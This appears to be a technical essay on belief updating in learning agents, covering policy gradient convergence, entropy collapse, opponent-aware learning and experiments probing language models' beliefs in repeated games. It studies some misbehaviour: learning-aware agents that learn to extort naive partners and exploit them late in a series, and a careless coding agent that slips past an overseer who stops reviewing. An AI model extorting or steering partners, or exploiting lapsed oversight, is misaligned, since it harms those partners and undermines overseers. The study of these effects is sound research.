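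Asking carries a 100-point penalty. The robot expects the operator to approve the job anyway, so it doesn't ask, and the load is likely to fall. If the robot and the operator both understood a question as a warning, the operator would stop the job. Tong calculates that this shared understanding would gain an average of 96 points over never asking. Over repeated rounds, the operator can also correct her belief by seeing how jobs turn out, or learn that the robot's questions are warnings.

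An overseer who can find errors only by looking for them may not get this second chance. Suppose someone supervises a coding agent that is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careless agent leaves a hidden fault in one task out of ten, while a careful agent leaves none. The overseer loses 50 points for each fault she misses. A review uses 1 point and finds any fault. If she considers only the current task, a review is worthwhile as long as she thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the agent is careless. After 14 reviews without a fault, her estimate falls to 19% and she stops reviewing.

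A careless agent has a 23% chance of passing all 14 reviews. If it does, the overseer then loses an average of 5 points per task, compared with 1 point for a review. Her misplaced trust can last, as it did for the agent that stopped spot-checking its partner's records. Reviewing one task in 20 indefinitely would use only 0.05 points per task and catch a careless agent after about 200 tasks on average.

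When the overseer reviews less of the agent's work, the agent also gets fewer corrections to learn from. If it assumes that she is still checking and interprets her silence as approval, it will become more confident in its preference model even though she has stopped testing it.

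## How agents trained by gradient descent differ

Most of the agents described so far keep an explicit probability for each type of partner, but a neural network trained by gradient descent usually doesn't. What it has learned about partners is in its weights and its activations. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often over thousands or millions of games. The activations are the intermediate results the network computes from its current input, which can include the history of the present game. Each new move changes the activations immediately, but it changes the weights only if training is still under way.

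A wrong impression in an agent's activations disappears when the history that caused it leaves the input, while a mistake in the weights affects every partner the agent meets. Developers usually freeze the weights before they deploy an agent, so a deployed agent adapts to a new partner only through its activations, a process called in-context inference.

Such an agent can still converge too soon in the error sense, but the stopping sense is hard to apply to an agent that doesn't state probabilities.

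### Three update rules

Suppose training continues while the agent plays the favour game. A Bayesian agent's log odds move by 2.2 after each reply to an offer, whether it starts out 50% sure of its partner or 99% sure.

A network could instead learn to predict whether the partner will return a favour. Developers usually train predictors on log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to what actually happened. Let q be the predicted probability of a returned favour, z its log odds (its "logit"), and y the outcome, 1 for a return and 0 for a refusal. If z were a single adjustable number, one training step with learning rate η would change it by

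$$\Delta z=\eta\,(y-q)$$

Unexpected replies therefore change the predictor more than expected ones, and at a constant learning rate it never stops adapting. Suppose a partner that has returned 90% of favours begins to return only 10%. With a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction falls below 50% after about 36 offers, whether the partner had been reliable for a month or for ten years. Like the Bayesian agent that gradually forgets old evidence, the predictor adapts quickly, but random slips can still mislead it.

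The third learner predicts nothing. It keeps one score for making an offer and one for defecting, and chooses between them at random, with an offer having probability p. (In a "softmax" policy like this one, an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score.) Policy gradient training raises the score of the chosen action in proportion to the points it earned. On average, each score moves by

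$$\eta\,p\,(1-p)\times(\text{difference in payoff})$$

One score rises and the other falls by this amount. *Small steps no more* (2025) derives this expression for the general case of two actions with random rewards.

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the agent makes offers half the time and 0.0099 when it makes them 1% of the time, so learning is about 25 times slower at 1%. It is slower because the agent makes an offer only about once in 100 days. With a learning rate of 0.1, a returned favour at p = 0.01 widens the gap between the scores by 0.59, which nearly doubles the odds of another offer. On days without an offer, the agent earns its usual points for defecting, which shifts the scores slightly the other way.

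| Learner | What moves | Change at 50% | Change at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | Log odds of a reciprocator, after a returned favour | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Predictor (learning rate 0.1) | Logit of a returned favour, after a returned favour | 0.05 | 0.099 |
| Policy gradient (learning rate 0.1) | Gap between the two scores, average per day with a reciprocator | 0.065 | 0.0026 |

If we ignore random variation, the policy gradient agent takes about 50 days with a reciprocator to get from 10% offers back to 50%. From 1% it takes about 420 days, and from 0.1% about 3,900. The policy gradient agent only slows down, while the Bayesian agent that gave up on a reciprocator stops altogether. In a relationship that lasts a year, this difference may matter little in practice.

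The policy gradient agent keeps learning because it chooses its actions at random, so it always has some chance of making an offer. If the same network always took the action with the higher score, it would stop making offers, as the Bayesian agent did, and a predictor would get no new replies to offers. Its predictions about offers might still change, because a network uses the same weights for many situations and training on one can alter its output in another, but there would be no new replies to correct them.

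### When policy gradient commits too early

Whether a learner can get stuck permanently depends on how fast its chance of trying alternatives falls. Suppose the agent has been defecting for some time, and its chance of making an offer on day t is 1/t. The chance that it makes no offer from day 2 through day 100 is 1%, and through day 1,000 it is 0.1%. This chance keeps shrinking towards zero, so the agent is certain to make another offer eventually. If the chance of an offer instead starts at one half and halves every day, there is a 29% chance that the agent never makes another offer.

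Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a measure, the committal rate, in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. It measures how fast the probability of all other actions shrinks if the agent happens to choose the same action every time. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α, where t is the number of updates, the committal rate is α. They prove that a learner can be certain of reaching the best action only if its committal rate for every worse action is at most 1. Ordinary softmax policy gradient has a rate of exactly 1. Two faster variants, natural and normalized policy gradient, have infinite rates, and each has some chance of settling permanently on a worse action.

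The natural gradient shows how fast updates cause premature convergence. It divides each update by the probability of the chosen action, which removes the slowdown at small p. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) tested it in *Beyond variance reduction* on a choice between an action that always pays 1 and another that always pays 0. They also subtracted a baseline from each reward, so that an action becomes more likely when its reward exceeds the baseline. With a baseline of −1, even a reward of 0 is high enough, so the agent reinforces whichever action it takes.

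On average, the natural gradient in this test still moves the agent's score towards the better action by the same amount at every p. But when the better action has a probability of 1%, the agent takes a step of 200 units in the right direction one time in 100, and a step of about 1 unit in the wrong direction the rest of the time. Each wrong step makes the next large correction less likely, and after enough wrong steps in a row, it never happens. In 100 runs of 200 steps each, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worthless action at three increasing step sizes.

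A baseline between 0 and 1 would have prevented this, since every update would then favour the better action. Baselines are normally used to reduce random variation in the updates, but Chung and colleagues show that the baseline with the least variation can make an agent settle on a worse action. In a problem with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, this baseline can lie below 0.7, so that choosing the second-best action reinforces it, and some of their runs settled on that action. The agent's current average reward worked better as a baseline in the same problem. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) later proved that using the average reward makes the natural gradient converge on the best action, and that it works by making updates less aggressive rather than by reducing their variation. Chung and colleagues also prove that an agent can avoid settling on a worse action by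 trying every action often enough, regardless of its current policy.

Mei and colleagues show that, without outside information about which action is best, a broad class of algorithms can either reach the best action with certainty, at a rate no faster than 1/t, or converge faster with some risk of never reaching it. They note that widely used algorithms such as PPO are based on the natural gradient, one of the faster, riskier methods, which would explain why developers often have to repeat a training run with different random seeds. If each run fails 20% of the time, five independent runs all fail about once in 3,000 attempts, so keeping the best run is a reasonable remedy. However, their theory assumes rewards without noise, and the rewards in the favour game are noisy.

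*Small steps no more* proves that an agent trained with ordinary softmax policy gradient converges to the best action with probability one at any constant learning rate, even with noisy rewards, as long as no two actions have exactly the same average reward. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to agents that score actions by weighted sums of features, under certain conditions on the features. Neither result covers deep networks or partners that change.

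The guarantee also doesn't cover how long convergence takes. *Does stochastic gradient really succeed for bandits?* (Baudry et al., 2025) found a sharp learning-rate threshold for problems with two actions, proportional to the difference between the actions' average rewards. Below the threshold, the total reward lost grows only with the logarithm of time, but above it, the loss can grow much faster on some problems.

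With more actions, the learning rate may have to be far smaller. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a case with two almost equally good actions and many bad ones. As the agent abandons the bad actions, both good ones gain probability, but whichever gets ahead by chance is chosen more often and pulls further ahead. By the time the agent has abandoned the bad actions, one of the good ones has nearly all the probability, and it may be the slightly worse one. In that case, the agent recovers slowly, as described above. If the two best actions differ by 0.1 points, the safe learning rate falls from the order of 0.1 to the order of 0.01.

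Lattimore proves this for a continuous-time approximation of the algorithm and reports simulations in which the ordinary version behaves the same way. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026), also by Lattimore, proves that a small enough learning rate keeps losses low in the ordinary version too. But choosing that rate requires knowing the difference between the best actions, which is part of what the agent is trying to learn. An agent with several similar ways of approaching a partner could therefore settle on one of them for reasons unrelated to the partner.

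### Falling entropy and lost plasticity

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning watch for early commitment by measuring the policy's entropy, which shows how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next words. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.69 when two words are equally likely and 0.056 when one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a training run for a search agent in which entropy fell steadily from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If every choice were between two words, the less likely word's probability would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%. The cause is a feedback loop in which training reinforces the responses that scored well, so the model produces fewer alternatives and has less chance of finding anything better. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes the result as premature convergence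 to suboptimal behaviour.

Rewarding the model for high entropy, the obvious remedy, can raise entropy too far. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that entropy collapsed under GRPO, a standard algorithm for training models to reason. Adding a direct reward for entropy made it grow out of control and destabilized the policy. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* reports that the existing remedy Clip-Higher prevented the collapse, but performance still stalled later. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) instead discards some of the model's sampled responses so that entropy follows a curve the developer has chosen. In its experiments, this outperformed earlier methods and let models keep improving with more data.

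Entropy is only a rough guide to whether a model has settled too soon. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance could rise without a loss of entropy, and that the relationship between the two depended heavily on the task. It traced the collapse in entropy mainly to words in responses that scored above the baseline, which fits Chung and colleagues' account of how reinforcement leads to commitment. It also found that models with more severe collapse were worse calibrated, so their confidence was a poorer guide to how often they were right. By contrast, the Bayesian agents stuck with reciprocators were well calibrated on average.

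These studies train models mostly on reasoning tasks, with no partner whose preferences the model has to infer. Entropy measures the spread of the model's word choices, not its uncertainty about a partner's preferences. A model might choose its words almost deterministically because it has accurately learned its partner's preferences. But a model whose outputs have lost most of their variety will tend to start the same way with every new partner, and if that approach doesn't reveal what the partner wants, it will seldom try another.

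Long training can cause a separate problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn from the data it does get. One cause is that some units output zero whenever their input is below a threshold. If training pushes such a unit's input below the threshold for every example, small changes to its incoming weights no longer affect its output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them. A network that loses many units this way has fewer left to represent a new kind of partner. More exploration would restore lost variety in behaviour, but it would not revive these units.

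### Why independent learners end up defecting

When two agents learn by policy gradient at the same time, they can stop cooperating even if neither holds a false belief. In a simultaneous-move prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if the partner cooperates with probability q, cooperating earns 3q on average and defecting earns 1 + 4q. Defecting therefore earns 1 + q more points in the current round, so every update favours defection unless cooperation affects later rounds.

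In the repeated game, cooperation can pay if the partner reciprocates. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability a after the agent cooperates and with probability b after it defects. If the agent is equally likely to cooperate or defect in the next round, the partner's cooperation will then be worth 3.5 points to it. With a discount factor of 0.9 and q at one half, cooperating pays only if

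$$0.9\times3.5\times(a-b)>1.5,\qquad\text{that is, } a-b>0.48$$

Two untrained agents react in much the same way to cooperation and defection, so a − b is close to zero. Both learn to defect. Once they do, neither gains anything by learning to reward cooperation, because the other never cooperates. Hutter (2021) notes in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* that plain gradient learners fail to learn tit-for-tat and end up defecting against each other even in repeated games.

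Each agent has learned the right response to its current partner, but its updates did not account for how its own behaviour affected what the partner learned. Researchers call such learners naive because they treat the other agent as a fixed part of the environment, even though it is also learning.

### Learning with the partner's learning in mind

Foerster and colleagues introduced the best-known alternative in 2018, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA). A naive learner adjusts its parameters to increase its payoff against the partner's present policy. A LOLA agent assumes that the partner is about to take a gradient step of its own, and tries to increase its payoff after that step:

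$$V_A\big(\theta_A,\;\theta_B+\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_B}V_B(\theta_A,\theta_B)\big)$$

Here the θs are the two agents' parameters, the Vs are their expected payoffs, and the gradient is the direction that most increases B's payoff. Hutter separates two effects. The agent anticipates where the partner's next step will lead, and it shapes that step by moving to parameters at which the direction that most increases the partner's payoff also helps the agent.

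In one of Hutter's examples, a proposer can split $10 evenly with a responder or keep $8 and offer $2. If the responder rejects the $2, both get nothing. A naive responder always learns to accept, since $2 is better than nothing, and the proposer learns to offer $2 once the probability of acceptance is above 5/8. In some situations, a LOLA responder learns to accept less often, because the threat of rejection makes the proposer's next update favour the even split.

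LOLA leads to mutual cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but two LOLA agents can also harm each other. In what Hutter calls the tandem game, both players want their own number to be high, but both lose if the sum is too high. Each LOLA agent raises its number because it expects the other to back down. Two naive learners end up with a total payoff of 0. By Hutter's formula, two LOLA agents end up with about −0.8 if they expect steps of size 0.1 from each other, and −12 if they expect steps of size 0.25. Hutter also found that in the game of chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, attempts to shape each other could lead both to drive straight on.

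LOLA also needs a model of how the partner learns, and when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly models the other as a naive learner. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi et al., 2024) removed the need for an explicit model. In its method, COALA-PG, a learning-aware agent plays a long series of games against a naive learner, which updates its weights after each batch of games. The learning-aware agent sees the history of the whole series and updates its own weights only at the end. The partner's learning is therefore part of its environment, so ordinary policy gradient can reinforce moves that increase its reward by changing the partner's later behaviour.

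The naive partner learns from the average of a batch of parallel games, so a single move affects how it later plays in all of them. COALA-PG therefore credits each move with the later rewards from the whole batch. A version without this correction failed to achieve cooperation.

The learning-aware agents learned extortion when they faced only naive learners. For example, suppose an agent cooperates 60% of the time after its partner cooperates, and never after its partner defects. A partner that always cooperates earns 1.8 points a round, while one that always defects earns 1. A naive learner therefore moves towards full cooperation, at which point the extorting agent earns 3.8 points a round. In the experiments, the learning-aware agents first encouraged their partners to cooperate, then exploited them towards the end of the series.

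When two extorting agents meet and each reciprocates only 60% of the other's cooperation, cooperation soon dies out. But 60% is above the 48% rate needed to make cooperation worthwhile, so each agent can gain by cooperating more. Meulemans and colleagues found that extortion turned into mutual cooperation when two learning-aware agents trained against each other.

They also trained mixed groups, in which learning-aware agents met both naive learners and one another without being told which was which. The learning-aware agents came to cooperate with one another. In groups with no naive learners, the agents kept defecting, because none of them could observe how a partner's learning responds to its behaviour. The mixed groups also did better in a simplified version of CleanUp, a game in which two players harvest apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Even the naive agents earned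 about 40% more there alongside COALA-PG agents than alongside agents trained by the comparison methods. The COALA-PG agents gained about 60%.

The same analysis explains some of LOLA's failures. When two LOLA agents look only a few steps ahead, the partner each imagines still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, and they learn to cooperate. When they look 20 steps ahead, the partner each imagines has become a naive learner that is easy to extort. Both agents then try to extort a partner that won't give in, and both earn little.

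### Naive and learning-aware at once

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) that one agent can play both roles, one in its activations and the other in its weights. They trained agents on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Half of each agent's games were against another learning agent, and half were against simple partners. Each simple partner was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents had to work out from the history what kind of partner they had.

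Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under two quite different training algorithms. Weis and colleagues then examined why. They first trained an agent only against the simple partners, and it learned to identify each one and adopt a good response within a single game, with no change to its weights. When they froze this agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort the frozen one, because a partner that adapts to what it sees can be steered. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other, and the agents moved towards cooperation, both within games and from one game to the next.

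When the researchers removed the need for inference, by telling the agents at the start who their partner was or by training them only against another learning agent, the agents ended in mutual defection. Uncertainty about the partner therefore supported cooperation here by giving the agents a reason to learn to adapt. The agents were small networks playing one simple game, and they learned how to respond to a partner, which doesn't require representing what the partner wants. The extortion step also shows a danger of fast in-context inference, because a partner can choose its moves to influence what the agent infers.

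### How training on many partners approximates Bayes

An agent trained by gradient descent can behave as if it were using Bayes' rule even though nobody programmed the rule into it. Suppose developers train a network to predict replies in 2,000 favour games, half with selfish partners and half with reciprocators. The agent makes an offer in every game, and on average 900 selfish partners and 100 reciprocators refuse. If the agent makes a second offer to all 1,000 of these partners, 90 of the selfish ones and 90 of the reciprocators return the favour. Partners who have refused once therefore return the second favour 18% of the time, and a network that minimises its average log loss will predict 18%.

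A Bayesian agent with a prior of 50% gives the same answer, because it is 90% sure that the partner is selfish and averages the two types' predictions accordingly. In general, after a history h, the prediction with the lowest average loss is

$$q(o\mid h)=\sum_k P(k\mid h)\,P(o\mid k,h)$$

where k runs over the kinds of partner in training and P(k | h) is the posterior. For any other prediction, the extra loss is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from this one. The frequencies in the training games serve as the prior, and the network carries out the update in its activations. The match is exact only if the network is large enough and training finds the best solution.

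The network is therefore limited by the partners it trained with. If no partner in training returned 60% of favours at random, training did not reward the network for handling such a partner well, and it may treat that partner as one of the familiar types, as the Bayesian agent with two types did. It may also do something else, because training doesn't determine how a network responds to histories unlike any in its training data.

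Even a broad mixture of partners can leave gaps. If a developer draws each of a simple partner's five probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1, only about one partner in three million will be within five percentage points of tit-for-tat on all five. An exact Bayesian could overcome such a small prior with a few dozen rounds of evidence, but a network would have met almost no such partners to learn from. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, games against other learning agents could fill part of this gap.

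The agent's behaviour in training also limits what it can learn. If it never made a second offer after a refusal, the training games would contain no evidence about how partners respond to one, and the network's predictions about those responses would not affect the loss. An agent that learned from its rewards could discover that early offers are worth making for their information, provided training counted the points from the whole game. But it would learn a rule suited to the length of the training games. If those lasted about ten days, it would be right to give up on a partner after one refusal. If its developer then deployed it with fixed weights in relationships of a hundred days, it would give up just as quickly, whereas a Bayesian agent that knew the new length would keep trying. With its weights fixed, the agent could not recover even slowly through policy gradient updates, and it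 would get new evidence only if it occasionally made an offer at random.

### Rare histories and the threats they carry

Training a predictor for average accuracy does little to make it accurate in rare situations, but cooperation often depends on what would happen in those situations. For example, when two agents have cooperated for a long time, neither has seen much of how the other responds to defection.

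Spiegler (2025), in *Machine-Learning to Trust*, analysed this with a chain of players. Each player loses θ by cooperating and gains 1 if the next player cooperates. Each sees only the previous player's decision. Cooperation is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the next player cooperates by at least θ. Players who form exact beliefs can sustain full cooperation by always cooperating after cooperation and cooperating with probability 1 − θ after a defection, which is just low enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

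Spiegler's players instead use a simplified model that groups situations together and predicts the average behaviour in each group. They choose the grouping that minimises the mean squared prediction error plus a penalty c for every group. With a single value of θ, a model that separates "after cooperation" from "after defection" is worth its extra penalty only if

$$p\,(1-p)\,\theta^2\ge c$$

where p is now the overall rate of cooperation. Under full cooperation, 1 − p is zero, so the model merges the two situations. It then predicts the same response to cooperation and defection, and the players have no reason to cooperate.

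With θ at 0.5 and a penalty of 0.01, players can sustain a cooperation rate of at most about 96%. At that rate, they still defect often enough to keep the threat in the model. If θ falls to 0.2, so that players give up less by cooperating, the limit drops to 50%, and no cooperation can last if θ is any lower. This is because a lower θ requires only a mild threat, which makes the responses to cooperation and defection too similar for the model to separate. Spiegler also shows that for any fixed penalty, the sustainable cooperation rate falls towards zero as the number of possible values of θ grows.

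Neural networks don't sort histories into explicit groups, and Spiegler's penalty is a simple substitute for the need to avoid overfitting a limited sample. His players also remember only one move, so their threats have to be weaker than grim trigger. But log loss has the same basic imbalance. If one round in 1,000 follows a defection, errors about those rounds make up a tiny part of the average loss. A network may therefore fail to learn the threat and predict that a long-standing partner would tolerate defection. An agent that acts on this prediction would end the cooperation.

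Developers could counter this by giving rare histories more weight or by adding training games in which one side deliberately defects. The random partners in Weis and colleagues' work have a similar effect because they defect often enough for the agents to learn from what happens next.

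## What experiments with language models show

A language model that keeps treating a partner who is willing to cooperate as selfish may have become certain too early, learned too little from good evidence, or stopped taking actions that would produce evidence. Its moves can look similar in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to control the evidence it receives, measure its beliefs, or both.

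### Learning a traveller's preferences

In their flight-booking task, Qiu and colleagues told the model which of three flights the traveller had chosen, regardless of which it had recommended, so its recommendations did not affect the evidence it received. After each round, they tested the model on 100 new sets of three flights, where random guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
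|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| People (with 48 of the 624 simulated travellers) | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Exact Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |

The untrained Gemma model was barely above chance after one round, while the Bayesian assistant scored 58% on the same evidence. Gemma had learned almost nothing from the first choice, so it was under-updating rather than settling too firmly on what that choice suggested. Gemini 1.5 Pro is harder to classify because it had learned something by the end of the first round. It may have improved little afterward because it under-updated or because it committed to its first guess, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Asking the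 models to reason step by step brought no meaningful improvement.

Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on ten five-round conversations for each of the 624 travellers. In one version, the assistant in the conversations always recommended the right flight. In the other, which they call Bayesian teaching, it recommended the Bayesian assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. All three models learned more from the guesses. Llama 3 8B reached 75% after five rounds, compared with 62% when it learned from correct answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 68% compared with 53%.

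A likely reason is that early in a conversation the right answer depends on preferences the traveller hasn't revealed. A model that learns from right answers has to imitate choices nobody could have predicted from the conversation, whereas the Bayesian guess depends only on what the traveller has revealed so far. With unlimited examples the two methods should lead to similar recommendations, because the unpredictable part of the right answers would average out. With ten conversations per traveller, the Bayesian guesses are less noisy training data.

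The skill carried over to other tasks. After Bayesian teaching on flights alone, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% in recommending hotels and from 54% to 73% in a shopping task with real products. Training on correct answers raised these scores only to 53% and 61%.

In tests with 500 human participants, the untrained models did surprisingly well after a single round but still didn't improve afterwards. Qiu and colleagues attribute the early success to people's predictable tastes, such as a liking for cheap flights, which the models could guess without learning anything about the individual. A good prior can therefore hide a failure to update. A developer who tested such an assistant on typical customers might be satisfied with it, even though it would keep making the same unsuitable suggestions to a customer with unusual tastes.

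The trained models also did better than the exact Bayesian assistant with these participants, whose choices didn't always match their stated preferences. The exact assistant rules out any set of preferences that is incompatible with a choice, so one careless choice can make it rule out the true set. This is the most extreme form of underestimating noise, and the trained models were less rigid.

### Beliefs inside the trained models

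A model can make Bayesian recommendations without holding Bayesian beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for such beliefs in the three versions of Gemma 2 9B in the table. They measured Bayes accuracy, the share of cases in which a model recommends the same flight as the exact assistant. It was 0.84 after Bayesian teaching and 0.69 after training on correct answers, while the untrained model stayed near one third.

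Both trained models were more decisive than the assistant, meaning they put more of their probability on the flight they chose. The assistant's decisiveness depends on a parameter β. For example, if one flight has an expected value 0.5 higher than another, the assistant chooses it 62% of the time when β is 1 and 88% when β is 4. Tsvilodub and colleagues set β to 4 for their comparison.

An assistant that only slightly favours a flight should still recommend it every time if it gains nothing from variety, so decisive choices alone don't show early certainty. After Bayesian teaching, the model's uncertainty partly followed the assistant's, with a correlation of 0.61 between the spread of their choices, compared with 0.30 after training on correct answers. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it put an average of 52% of its probability on the assistant's second choice and only 17% on the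 third. Decisiveness would matter more in the favour game, where an agent that distrusts its partner gets new evidence only if it still makes occasional offers.

Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that estimate a quantity from a network's activations, to recover the assistant's beliefs about the traveller. The probes were more accurate on the Bayesian-taught model. The researchers then replaced part of the activations with a pattern typical of a particular preference, such as a strong wish for a low price, and checked whether the recommendation changed when the assistant's would have. The Bayesian-taught model responded correctly 77% of the time, where chance is about 50%. The other trained model did so only 52% of the time, so it seems to have made little use of the beliefs that the probes found in it.

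In a further test, the researchers fed each model's decoded beliefs into the exact formula for choosing a flight. Bayes accuracy rose by 0.02 for the Bayesian-taught model and by 0.09 for the other model. Part of the other model's shortfall therefore came from not using what it had learned. The evidence comes from small models on one task. The intervention also worked only when it covered eight layers and 33 successive tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes), so it doesn't identify a single place where the model stores its belief.

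### Updates that shrink during a game

Five rounds are too few to show what happens to beliefs in a long relationship. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tracked the beliefs of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B over longer games. In one experiment, the model played a repeated game with two moves, A and B, against an opponent of one of two types. The prompt gave the full history of the game and the probability that each type would choose each move.

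For each round, the researchers compared the change in the model's log odds with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes:

$$\hat\Delta_t=\log\frac{\hat b_t(z)}{\hat b_t(z')}-\log\frac{\hat b_{t-1}(z)}{\hat b_{t-1}(z')},\qquad \Lambda_t=\log\frac{P(o_t\mid z)}{P(o_t\mid z')}$$

Here $\hat b_t(z)$ is the model's probability for type z after round t, and $o_t$ is the opponent's move. In one of the prompts, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second plays it 63% of the time. The log odds of the second type should therefore rise by 0.81 whenever the opponent plays A and fall by 0.67 whenever it plays B, regardless of the round.

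The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the actual and the correct changes over many games. It doesn't detect changes that are too large or too small by a constant factor. A model that always moved half as far as it should would still score a perfect 1, but the slope of a line fitted to the same data would show the error, with a value of 0.5.

With Llama 3.1 70B, the slope for beliefs decoded from the activations with probes was close to 1 in the early rounds but had fallen to less than half its initial value by round 10. It fell even sooner in a card game and in a word game about a hidden identity. The model's stated beliefs were less coherent than the decoded ones at the start, and they also deteriorated.

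This is also under-updating. The opponent's moves didn't depend on the model's, so every round provided evidence, and the whole history stayed in the prompt. One possible cause, which Sobotka and colleagues didn't test, is that the model's estimate depends on how often the opponent has played A and too little on how many rounds that figure covers. A fourth move can raise the frequency from 1 in 3 to 2 in 4, or 17 percentage points, while a fifteenth move that is equally strong evidence can raise it from 7 in 14 to 8 in 15, or only 3 points. Another possible cause is that the model uses some parts of the history more than others. The probes recovered the opponent's first and latest moves from the activations most easily and its mid-game moves least easily.

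Some of the decline may also be harmless. Moving from 99% to 99.5% changes the log odds by 0.7, nearly as much as an A should in the example, but it would rarely affect a decision. After 15 rounds with the types in that prompt, a Bayesian would typically be about 98% sure, so a model that rounds its answers or never states more than 99% will seem to update less and less. The same decline would be harmful if the opponent changed its behaviour, because the model would be slow to detect the change.

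Sobotka and colleagues repeated the experiments on stated beliefs with GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose activations they could not inspect. Over 500 games, both the coefficient and the slope declined in all three models. The decline was slower in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in a scratchpad before answering. These two models also stated much more accurate beliefs in almost every test.

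The same study shows that inferring a model's beliefs from its moves can be misleading. The three open models could have earned more in about 95% of games by choosing the best response to the belief decoded from their activations. One reason was a preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best move, but it was much less reliable when B was best. This bias mostly disappeared in the reasoning models. GPT-5.4 mini would have gained from following its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of games with two moves, but in 28.1% of games with three.

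### Using a belief and inferring one

In *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), GPT-5.4 used correct information about an opponent well but had trouble inferring that information. The study used a hide-and-seek game with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point by choosing the same place as the hider, and the hider wins one by choosing a different place. The opponents were programs that learn from the model's moves, and the most sophisticated also reason about how the model learns. Because the researchers wrote every program's rules, they knew exactly what each opponent believed and how likely it was to choose each place.

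Researchers showed GPT-5.4 recorded games and asked what the opponent would do next. In one condition, the model first had to report how likely the opponent thought it was to choose a given place. In another, the researchers supplied the correct figure, which raised the share of best moves on the same 54 decisions from 67% (36) to 96% (52). When they supplied false figures, made by shuffling the correct ones among decisions, the model chose worse, so the content of the belief mattered and not just its presence in the prompt.

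GPT-5.4's own estimates of the opponents' beliefs were poor. In a separate set of 24 games, their mean squared error was 0.027 (a typical error of about 16 percentage points), while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.013 (about 11 points). The opponents' beliefs were seldom far from 50%, so the model reported patterns that weren't there or got their direction wrong. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before predicting the next move didn't clearly improve its predictions.

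When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the opponents' exact update rules, it computed the probability of the next move to within 0.001 on 52 of 54 decisions. It could do the arithmetic, but it could not work back from a short record of moves to the process that produced them. The games were recordings, so exploration played no part in this failure. The failure resembles choosing a wrong hypothesis more than refusing to change a belief, and it doesn't fit neatly under early certainty or under-updating.

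A smaller model also depended on supplied information, even after training. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to predict the opponents' probabilities from the history and a description of the opponent's type and settings. Without the description, its error on a new set of games rose from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training helped when half the examples left out the description. On other games without the description, the error was then about a third lower than after equal training that always included it. The gain was uneven, and predictions about the simplest kind of opponent got worse.

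The study is limited as evidence about preferences because the rules state the opponent's goal. One player's gain is also the other's loss, so there are no opportunities for cooperation that a model could miss. The result on supplied beliefs comes from only six games. Xie and colleagues point out that a simple rule could use the supplied figure, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model represents what its opponent thinks.

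### A reciprocator mistaken for a defector

The closest match to the favour game is a study of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had it play 250 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, 50 against each of five scripted opponents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but they told the model only that there was a 70% chance of another round, and they showed it only the last ten rounds.

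The researchers cut off the model's written reasoning after each sentence and had the model pick the opponent's strategy from five options, then choose a move. They recorded the probability of every answer. The table gives the averages before the model wrote any reasoning and after it finished.

| Opponent | Correct identification, before and after reasoning | Probability of the best move, before and after reasoning |
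|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2%, 88% | 27%, 83% |
| Always defects | 91%, 96% | 34%, 94% |
| Random | 0%, 26% | 32%, 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10%, 21% | 41%, 88% |
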